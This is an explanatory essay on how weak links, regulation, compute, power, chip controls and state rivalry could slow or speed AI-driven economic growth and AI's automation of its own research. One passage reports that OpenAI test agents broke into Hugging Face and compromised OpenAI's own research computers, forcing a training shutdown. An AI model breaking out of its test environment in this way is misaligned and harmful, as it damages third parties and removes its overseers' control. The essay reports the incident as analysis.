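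The gain is much larger if the workers and capital that used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. When nine tenths of tasks are automated, the last tenth can have ten times as many workers and machines. Output then rises tenfold a second time, so the total gain is 1/(1 − s)², or a hundredfold. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives this hundredfold figure, and the table extends it to other cases, showing output as a multiple of its starting level.

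| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, nothing else moves | σ = 0.5, workers and capital move | σ = 0.3, nothing else moves | σ = 0.3, workers and capital move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| One third | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| Half | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

People who disagree about AI and growth are often making different assumptions. Jones and Tonetti (*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026) consider an AI that can do unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up half of all paid work and are worth a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. But this calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so the replaced workers in effect sit idle. If they all found equally productive work on the remaining tasks, GDP would rise by 78%.

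The real figure is probably between those two and gets closer to the higher one over time. An accountant can't start work as an electrician next week, but over twenty years fewer young people will train as accountants and more as electricians.

Erdil and Besiroglu caution that the supply of AI workers would not be unlimited. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers of human ability. They also say they don't know what share of tasks would be hard to automate cheaply. If it were a quarter rather than a tenth, output would rise sixteenfold instead of a hundredfold.

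### What a law that requires a human would cost

A law that reserves tasks for people limits s. If people must do 10% of all tasks, output can't rise more than a hundredfold at σ = 0.5, however good AI becomes. If they must do 30%, output can rise at most about elevenfold.

How much work the law reserves for people determines the ceiling. Suppose a doctor takes ten minutes to read a scan. A law that requires a doctor to read every scan reserves all ten minutes, while one that requires a doctor to check the software's report might reserve only one. AI could then do 90% of the work, though a one-minute check may protect patients less.

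A law that reserves tasks for people reduces output by a larger share as AI improves. Suppose it reserves 1% of all tasks, all of which AI could otherwise do. When AI can do half of the economy's tasks, the law reduces output by about 4%. When AI can do 99%, the law reduces output by three quarters, because the reserved tasks are now half of everything people still do. Repealing the law could therefore become extremely valuable, even if few companies would bother to fight it today.

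Weak links also make an economy fragile. If an attack cut a task with a weight of 1% to a hundredth of its normal level, the economy's output would halve, whereas an unlimited supply of that task would add only 1%. Jones therefore argues that weak links may make AI's harms arrive sooner even as they delay its benefits. Someone who uses AI to hack the financial system doesn't have to wait for any industry to reorganise.

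### The same gain at different speeds

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output in one year is at least 30% above its previous peak. At 30% a year, output takes about 17.5 years to rise a hundredfold. If the same rise takes 50 years, growth averages 9.6% a year, roughly China's rate for three decades after 1980. A delay can therefore prevent explosive growth without leaving people any poorer in the end. Erdil and Besiroglu concede this and say they can't rule out long delays.

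Delays in adopting AI make growth less explosive only if they spread the gain out over time. If every industry waited 20 years and then adopted AI at once, growth would be just as explosive, only later. Obstacles that delay industries by different lengths of time smooth growth more than an obstacle that delays them all equally.

Growth also stays smooth only if the last tasks are slow to automate. Suppose the automated share of tasks rose from zero to 90% in equal steps over 50 years, with workers and capital free to move. Growth would start below 4% a year but pass 30% in the final two years, because each step would automate a larger share of the remaining tasks. To keep growth steady at 9.6% a year, AI would have to take over about 4.5% of the *remaining* tasks each year.

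### Simulating the next fifty years

Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly that has happened in the past. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines once machines become cheaper. The firm gains nothing at the moment it switches, because the two cost the same then, but it gains afterwards because machines improve faster than people do.

Official statistics don't record which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2%, close to the rate the whole economy would need for the hundredfold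 rise over 50 years.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks by 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. But these estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's figure for the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that figure, the gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

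Two simulations of the future include a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. One simulation assumes that AI continues the automation of the past 70 years. The other assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

Jones and Tonetti's results have changed as they revised the paper. In the table, the January figures come from a draft in which they warned that the numbers would change, the March figures from the next draft, and the May figures from Jones's talk.

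| Version, 2026 | If AI continues the past: income compared with steady 2% growth | If every industry resembles computers: growth by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4% higher by 2040, 19% by 2060 | Not reported |
| March | 3% higher by 2040, 13% by 2060 | Almost 10% a year |
| May | 4% higher by 2040, 15% by 2060 | 13% a year |

The slower simulation has barely changed. In the May version, growth reaches only 2.3% by 2040 and 3.0% by 2080. The faster one has sped up, and in the March draft income became infinite before 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so that result mainly shows that the feedback has become too strong for the model to describe. The faster simulation also starts with growth of more than 4% a year, about double the usual US rate. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

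The simulations also consider three possibilities for the last tasks: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slower simulation, incomes in the three cases are almost identical for 75 years, so a permanent law reserving 3% of tasks for people would make little difference to anyone now working. In the faster simulation, the same law could prevent an economic explosion in the 2050s.

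A long tail of tasks that are slow to automate doesn't by itself rule out explosive growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models automation that improves as firms gather data. In this model, if automation eventually reaches every task, the last part of the process is always slow, but growth can still explode while wages stagnate.

### How weak are the links?

Jones and Tonetti have changed their assumed elasticity of substitution more than their headline results. An early draft used 0.5, which gave a 50% gain when AI took over one-third of GDP, as quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*. The March draft used 0.3. By July they were using 0.2, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. An elasticity of 0.2 would also explain why, in the published version of Jones's essay, replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by 19% (Conversable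 Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

Nobody has directly measured σ for the whole economy's tasks. Economists have instead measured how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts this at 0.3 and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat such figures as an upper limit on σ because the figures partly reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines, which σ excludes. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from another review and apply it to tasks without treating it as an upper limit.

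Jones and Tonetti's reading of those studies is more convincing. They also point out that the share of American business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew rapidly. We would expect this drop if σ is below 1, though it doesn't show how far below.

Output can grow a lot even if the elasticity is low. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 27-fold once AI does 90% of tasks and workers can move to the rest, although Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that values below about a third would block massive increases. The elasticity matters most while people still do a large share of the work, and not at all if they do none.

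Bayesian Investor makes that last point against Jones, and expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The forecast relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete ever longer tasks, which the blog extends to physical work. But that finding comes from software tasks, which are weak evidence about robots. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

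### Is past automation a fair guide?

The industry data behind these simulations end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain little or nothing about today's AI. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. AI might change the relationships that Jones and Tonetti estimate from past data, for example by helping scientists choose better experiments. The simulation based on the computer industry partly addresses this problem, but its speed is still based on an older technology.

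Coey also objects that research in the model improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Jones's own account gives them a reason to, since the scarcest steps earn the highest returns. The objection is strong when the bottleneck is technical, but when the bottleneck is a law, a company that wants those returns has to spend its money on lobbying instead of research.

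Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow with investment. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 that computing hardware equivalent to one human worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its income could grow by 30% a year, even with no new inventions. The calculation assumes that AI can substitute for people throughout the economy, and it leaves out the cost of robots. It also relies on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing a human brain does. If the high end of that estimate is right, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices.

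Other evidence suggests that the feedback loop may be weaker than in the simulations. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth stayed weak. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues on four decades of company records. They found that firms were getting at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and were about as good at turning them into growth. Something else was slowing all firms down. EIG's candidates include slower spread of ideas between firms, slower workforce growth, and incumbents that use political connections against competitors. If EIG is right, millions of AI researchers would add less to growth than the simulations imply.

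### Can new firms avoid the slow step?

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks. Their model allows new ways to do an old task, such as using a tractor instead of an ox, but it doesn't let firms drop a task altogether, as real firms sometimes do. For example, video rental shops needed someone to put returned tapes back on the shelf, and streaming companies eliminated that task without automating it because they had no tapes.

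A new firm can likewise design its work around AI from the start, as Waymo did by running its own taxis instead of selling software to taxi companies. That can remove an organisational weak link much faster than an old firm could reorganise. Starting fresh helps less with legal weak links, since a new clinic has to obey the same rule about doctors as an old hospital. A firm might still avoid the rule by moving to another state or offering a product it doesn't cover.

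A group of highly automated firms might grow faster than the rest of the economy by trading mostly with one another. In a discussion of *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubts that they could separate so easily, because almost every product depends on steel, concrete or copper wire within about three steps of its supply chain. By this reasoning, a self-sufficient industrial colony in the Australian outback would have to make nearly everything itself. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) uses such links between firms to help explain why some countries stay poor, since a problem at one supplier also reduces its customers' output.

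New firms can avoid slow steps in their own work more easily than slow steps at their suppliers. The more they have to buy from the rest of the economy, the less this helps. A builder needs materials, land and permits for every house, so it benefits less than a software company, which needs electricity and computers.

### Physical, legal and organisational links

Some weak links would remain even if every government and manager wanted to remove them. AI can't create more land or minerals, and power stations take time to build. Scientific progress may also have to wait for real-world experiments. Cold Takes, a blog that argues AI could transform this century, acknowledges this in *Weak point in most important century full automation*. A cancer trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however quickly AI designed the drug.

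Jones and Tonetti list several jobs that people seem likely to keep for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. They treat these simply as tasks that machines can't yet do, but the jobs are slow to automate for different reasons, and different changes would speed them up.

| Slow step | Kind of weak link | What would speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying energy and minerals | Physical, and legal where permits are slow | More construction, faster permits |
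| Testing a drug | Physical and legal | Earlier signs of whether it works, if regulators accept them |
| Rewiring an old building | Physical, then legal | Dexterous robots, then changes to electricians' licensing |
| Reading a scan | Mostly legal for common conditions | Permission for software to work alone |
| Running a kindergarten | Legal, and what parents want | New staffing rules, if parents trusted the alternative |
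| Finishing a partly automated job | Organisational | Automating the remaining tasks together |

The effect in the last row can make AI look useless for years. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, shows that automating the first few tasks in a job may add little or nothing to output when doing one task makes a worker better at the others. For example, an editor may keep checking facts that software could check, because stopping might make them worse at judging arguments. Automating the related tasks too adds more, because the editor no longer needs the practice.

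## Do the brakes reach the laboratories that build AI?

A hospital that wants AI to read scans alone needs the FDA's permission, an insurer willing to cover mistakes and a new way of organising its radiologists. AI companies can use their newest models to help build the next ones without any of these, so AI could keep improving while such requirements delay its use in most of the economy.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It thinks the adopters who matter most are the laboratories themselves, the government and the military. Laboratories are lightly regulated, know how to use AI better than anyone and start using new models immediately. If those models speed up AI research, slow adoption in places like hospitals does not delay the next generation of models.

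All three brakes are weak inside a laboratory. Rules about AI products mostly apply when a company offers the product to other people, and China's generative AI rules explicitly exempt internal use. The same managers control the researchers, computers and models, so nobody has to wait for a partner to move first. Staff also need little persuading to use AI. According to OpenAI, 95% of its own employees use plugins, which connect its AI to other software. At the businesses that use its AI most, only 21% of active users use plugins in a given week, and at typical businesses only 9% do.

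Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI research might speed up. But they argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so its effects would arrive slowly even if research sped up without limit.

### How much AI research does AI do?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave figures for several kinds of research work inside the company.

| Work | Result | Main limitation |
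|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026 | Measures quantity, not quality |
| Speeding up a training program | 52 times as fast in April 2026, against 3 times in May 2025 | People chose the goal and the test |
| Running a research project | AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap, two researchers 23% | The method did not work as well on full-size models |
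| Choosing the next step | Claude's choice beat the researcher's 64% of the time | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times as fast. In the research project, the agents had to find out how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. The two researchers spent about a week on the same problem.

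In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Another reason to discount such estimates is that the programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they achieve, so three agents that fail all day still count as three workdays. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

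By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Both companies therefore describe AI that does much of the routine work while people decide what is worth doing. Anthropic argues that this is enough to speed up progress considerably, because most advances come from trying many small changes rather than from brilliant ideas. It also expects human review to become the next bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

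### When would progress sustain itself?

Faster research doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because good ideas become harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out under what conditions AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more researchers or chips.

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research leads to better algorithms. This loop sustains itself if the strengths of the three effects, multiplied together, exceed 1.

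Cunningham and colleagues have estimates for two of the three. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the strength of the effect of research on algorithms at 1. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, and put the effect of better algorithms on that index at about 6.5. If r is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index, the condition is

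1 × 6.5 × r > 1

so r must be above about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than the older one did.

To estimate r so far, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model released that month. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's employees estimate, productivity has risen by an average of 9% per point. For that average to be 15%, AI would have to make them about nine times as productive.

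At 9% per point, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to further improvements of about 5.5%, then 3%, and so on toward zero. Above the threshold, each improvement would be larger than the last.

The margin is thin, though. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Using that number in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. They call their calibration very rough and think the gain per point is rising. Their result is weak evidence that AI progress doesn't yet sustain itself, and is of little use for predicting 2027.

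Laboratories have weak links too. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one, the total would fall by half, but it couldn't fall further until AI could improve the other. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and some better algorithms show their benefits only in larger models. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and 10% on final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers, most of them might therefore be waiting for chips and electricity.

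### Grid connections and angry neighbours

A laboratory can change its code without outside approval, but to build a data centre it needs land, permits and a grid connection, and neighbours can object.

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that, under governments' stated policies, data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the projection, slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting growth. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data centres than local grids can now support, so some will never open.

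Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over three years, developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion. That is less than a tenth of what companies worldwide are spending on AI in 2026 alone, and a developer who loses one site can often look for another. Opposition would matter more if whole states blocked data centres, as some did driverless cars.

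Some in the industry expect much faster growth than the IEA does. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that he expects companies to add 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The IEA's projection implies that AI facilities will draw only about 44 gigawatts more in 2030 than in 2025, averaged over the year. Data centres don't always run at full power, but that can't explain a difference this large. If the IEA is closer to the truth, electricity will keep the industry much smaller than Patel expects.

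A power shortage could make AI more expensive for ordinary users and slow its spread before it slows research at the leading laboratories. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each started 2026 with about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity or less and will end it with more than 5. A megawatt of computing, a thousandth of a gigawatt, typically costs $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one, so companies that earn less can't match its bids.

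### Do chip controls slow the frontier or split it?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Patel told Dwarkesh that China accounted for 30–35% of the computing added worldwide that year and now accounts for less than 10% of new AI computing. He attributes the fall partly to the restrictions and partly to American investors, who fund start-ups more readily than Chinese investors do.

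Chinese laboratories got round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

*The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Its best model would then be at least a year old just before each release, instead of about six months old. At the current pace of progress, an extra six months would cut the length of the tasks that model can handle, relative to the frontier, to a third of what it would otherwise be.

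The shortage of chips limits experiments more than it limits any single training run. Patel estimates that Anthropic never used more than about 200 megawatts at once in the main stage of training its Mythos model. Most leading Chinese laboratories have 100 to 200 megawatts each. One of them might be able to train a similar model, but it would have to stop nearly everything else for about two months. Anthropic can train such a model with a small fraction of its computers while its researchers use the rest to test ideas for the next one.

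China has responded by building up its own chip industry, which Patel says receives more in subsidies than the rest of the world's chip industries combined. He expects Chinese factories to supply 5 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing in 2028. He thinks China could plausibly add 50 gigawatts from all sources in 2029, but if most of the chips were Chinese, those 50 gigawatts might do only as much work as 20 gigawatts of American chips.

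The controls therefore slow Chinese laboratories without slowing American ones, which may even find chips easier to buy when Chinese companies can't bid for them. They also give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that the United States can't cut off. Over a few years the controls widen the gap between the two blocs, and over a longer period they may create two separate industries. Patel thinks their importance will depend on how long AI takes to automate its own research. The United States could gain a large lead if that happens before China has enough chips, but China has time to catch up if it takes much longer.

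### Who holds back a finished model?

China requires a security assessment for some AI services offered to the public, and it can use that assessment to hold a model back. California and New York don't require laboratories to ask permission before training or releasing a model.

OpenAI imposed the best-documented interruption of 2026 on itself. In July, agents in one of its tests broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its research computers, and on 20 July it shut down its training system, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

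On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and confined it to more secure computers. Over the following week, OpenAI's computing for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and computing for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A restriction on one model can therefore delay that model while leaving the total amount of research almost unchanged.

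Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Patel complained that safety measures and regulation were slowing American laboratories more than Chinese ones. His examples were OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's decision to hold back its strongest model. OpenAI had released Astra, a later version, by November, so customers waited months rather than years.

Governments have begun to pay more attention to what laboratories do before they release a model. Cunningham and colleagues see the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos as a sign that politics could slow AI even if the technology could accelerate. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*). Liability usually falls on whoever adopts AI, but this lawsuit concerns a laboratory's own tests. If California wins, laboratories may have to treat research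 as a legal risk. Proposals to let the federal government block risky training had not become law by early December.

### Could slow adoption starve the laboratories?

An AI laboratory needs money for computers even if no rule applies to it. Some of that money comes from customers, so if hospitals and banks are slow to buy AI, the next model might be smaller or arrive later. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even minor obstacles to using AI would slow revenue growth and therefore the growth of computing.

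Patel's figures allow a rough estimate of how strong this link is. He estimates that a laboratory uses about 40% of its computing to serve customers and 60% for research and training. A laboratory that spends $100 on computing would therefore spend $40 of it on serving customers. If each dollar of that $40 brings in $5 of revenue, about the most Anthropic has earned, the laboratory collects $200. Its sales could fall by half and still cover all of its computing, though not its staff.

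But the leading laboratories have been roughly tripling their computing each year. If next year's computing costs $300, revenue has to rise by half or investors have to supply the missing $100. At $3 per dollar, closer to what Patel thinks is typical, the laboratory collects only $120, and revenue would have to grow two and a half times. A laboratory could survive slow adoption fairly easily but be unable to keep expanding its computing at the same rate.

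So far, adoption has been fast enough for the laboratories' revenue to grow quickly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it roughly triples each year, and by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion a year by July. AI is still a small expense for most firms, so much of this revenue probably comes from a few customers who use a great deal. At the tenth of businesses that use OpenAI's products most, each active user generates 8.3 times as much AI output as one at a typical business, up from 2.6 times in January. Laboratories can grow for some time by selling to software companies and trading firms while hospitals are still deciding whether to adopt AI.

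Investors are a less secure source of money. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, over ten times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Patel expects roughly $2 trillion in 2027 and says the laboratories' own earnings can't yet pay for that, so cloud companies and lenders have to believe that many more customers will come. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. If adoption disappoints investors, they could withdraw money much faster than customers cancel subscriptions. Slow adoption is a weak brake on research today, but it could quite suddenly become a strong one, especially as each generation of data centres costs more than the last.

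### What happens if ability runs ahead of use?

If laboratories keep improving AI while rules and habits hold back its use, the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for will grow. That gap may close gradually or all at once.

Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 people, and 100 of them leave each year. Every year, AI becomes able to do another 10% of the original work. If the insurer adopts AI as it improves, it can stop replacing the people who leave and dismiss nobody. Now suppose a law forbids this use of AI for five years, so the insurer keeps hiring. When the law ends, AI can do half of the work and the insurer still has 1,000 staff. The law protected jobs for five years, but the insurer must now decide what to do about 500 jobs at once, when it could have reduced its staff gradually.

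The gap closes abruptly only if the main obstacle is one that can end quickly. A legislature can repeal a law in a day, and firms that were waiting for one another can switch together once enough of them commit. But a firm that still has to redesign its work can't catch up in a day. For the insurer, repeal might be only the start of several years of reorganisation. A long legal delay is therefore most likely to end in a shock when the work is already easy to hand over to AI.

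Laboratories may widen the gap themselves. Patel expects them to devote a growing share of their computing to research, even if they could earn more in the short run by serving customers. He also thinks a laboratory might keep its best model to itself for six months, for safety or to stay ahead of competitors. At the current pace of progress, a model six months ahead of the public ones could handle tasks about three times as long as the public models can.

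The gap could also be smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI research from the broad ones the economy needs. AI might improve very quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much more slowly at work such as judging a disputed insurance claim. Ending a legal ban would then change little, because insurers would have little to adopt. Narayanan's view that AI must now learn from use supports the same conclusion, since a model that nobody uses for insurance would get few chances to learn the job.

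Some effects of a new ability don't depend on wide adoption. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to find flaws in their software. In the first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the organisations' main problem became fixing them fast enough. An attacker with a similar model could exploit flaws before they were fixed.

Outsiders may not know how wide the gap is. Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They suggest that governments revise any plans that assume a slow transition if AI comes to do more than half of that research. Laboratories can best measure that share, but each may hesitate to publish figures that could help competitors or attract regulators. This is also a coordination failure, but it hides progress instead of slowing it. OpenAI now publishes some figures voluntarily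 and thinks governments should require every such company to do the same.

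## Does rivalry wear the brakes down?

The ten firms in the supply chain left useful AI unused because none wanted to move first. Rival states, however, can end up developing AI faster than any of them would like, since each is afraid to hold back.

### When neither side can afford to wait

Suppose two states each choose whether to race ahead with advanced AI or hold back until they understand its risks.

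| | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| A state that holds back gets | 3 | 0 |
| A state that races gets | 4 | 1 |

A state's payoff is 1 higher if it races than if it holds back, whatever the other state does. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Rival states need more than the trust that would have been enough for the ten firms. Each firm would gain by converting once it believed the others would, but a state that is certain its rival will hold back can still gain by racing. An agreement between states therefore needs a penalty worth more than 1 and some way to detect cheating.

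If the states make this choice every year, the threat of future racing can act as the penalty. Suppose a state that catches its rival racing will race every year from then on. The cheat gains 1 in each year before discovery and loses 2 in each year after it. If discovery takes one year, a state has no reason to cheat if it values next year's result at least a third as much as this year's. If discovery takes five years, that threshold rises to about 80%. Fast detection therefore makes restraint much easier, but it won't deter a state that expects to win for good before anyone notices.

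The choice also depends on how dangerous leaders think AI is. Suppose both governments came to expect an accident that would lower both their payoffs by 2 if either raced. Racing alone would then yield 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so each state would hold back as long as it expected the other to. Each would still race if the other did, because it would suffer the accident anyway. The two states would then be in the same position as the ten firms, and trust could solve their problem.

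### Why rules might give way

Erdil and Besiroglu judged in 2023 that regulation was unlikely to block explosive growth. They argue that AI able to replace most human labour would be worth far more than any other recent invention, so companies would try hard to get round restrictions and governments would want to lift them. Such AI could also bring an overwhelming military advantage, so some governments would probably break any agreement to restrict it.

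Enforcement may also get harder as training gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that AI is fairly easy to regulate while training needs enormous data centres. But they cite estimates that the efficiency of computer-vision algorithms doubles every 9 or 16 months, and that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. If both trends lasted a decade, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350,000 at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and $6,000 at the faster one. At $6,000, inspecting a few laboratories would no longer be enough to enforce the rules, and a government would need constant surveillance of everyone who could afford to train such a model.

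That calculation is about the cost of reproducing an existing ability. A limit on the largest training runs could still delay abilities that only the largest runs produce.

Britain's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself is their closest historical parallel. It banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but between the 1780s and the 1840s people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints. One skilled worker, Samuel Slater, memorized the design of a spinning mill, left for the United States in 1789 and helped build one in Rhode Island. By the 1840s Britain regarded the bans as futile and repealed them.

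The British case is better evidence about denying a technology to rivals than about holding it back everywhere, because Britain never tried to restrict the machines at home. It is therefore a closer parallel to today's chip controls than to a rule about AI in hospitals. Chips may also be easier to control than spinning machines were, since no one person can memorize how to build a chip factory.

### One permissive country can be enough

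In regulatory arbitrage, a company moves an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. It needs only one willing government, so a worldwide limit holds only if every government keeps it. Suppose 20 countries could host an advanced AI laboratory, and each independently had a 90% chance of keeping a strict rule. The chance that all 20 would keep it is about 12%. If only two countries could host such a laboratory, the chance that both would keep the rule is 81%.

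Most leading laboratories are in the United States and China, so for now the second figure is closer to reality. Cheaper training would bring reality closer to the first.

Arbitrage can lead to regulatory competition, in which governments relax their rules to attract companies or keep them from leaving. In a law article, Lancieri and colleagues suggest that countries with similar interests may respond by forming clubs with common rules, though the stakes also push countries towards isolation. A club could restrain development if it included every country able to build advanced AI, but not if China or the United States stayed out, however many others joined.

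Moving to another jurisdiction helps a company develop a product more than it helps the company sell one. Uber could move its test cars from California to Arizona, but driverless cars in Arizona are no use to a passenger in Boston. They can still weaken resistance in Boston over time by showing people there a service they don't have.

### Technologies that people have held back

AI Impacts, the research group Katja Grace founded, has studied technologies that people resisted even though someone had a strong incentive to use them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace's examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that contributes to about half a million deaths a year. American regulators barred trials of strep A vaccines in people from the 1970s to the 2000s.

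Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear. Farmers in the EU grow only one genetically modified crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. In the United States, more than 90% of maize and soya is genetically modified. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, even though the United States has no federal law against it.

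These cases show that restraint can last for decades, but not all of them involved giving up a large gain. Nuclear power stations became expensive to build, partly because of regulation. European farms avoid much of the cost of rejecting genetically modified crops by importing modified soya to feed their animals.

| Technology | What a country gains by breaking ranks | How others can tell | Result |
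|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | A major new industry | With difficulty, because workers carried the designs in their heads | It spread despite Britain's ban |
| Nuclear weapons | Protection from rivals, or power over them | Inspections, satellites and test explosions | Nine countries have them |
| Nuclear power | Electricity, which other fuels can also supply | Reactors are easy to see | Some countries gave it up and others expanded it |
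| Genetically modified crops | Somewhat cheaper food and feed, which it could also import | Laboratory tests | The EU grows very little, the Americas a lot |
| Human cloning | Almost nothing | With difficulty, until someone announces a birth | No confirmed case |

The size of the gain and the ease of detection both matter, but the threat from a rival seems to matter most. Germany doesn't become less secure when a French reactor opens, and no country has to clone people because its neighbour does. But a government whose enemy is building nuclear weapons has much more reason to build its own.

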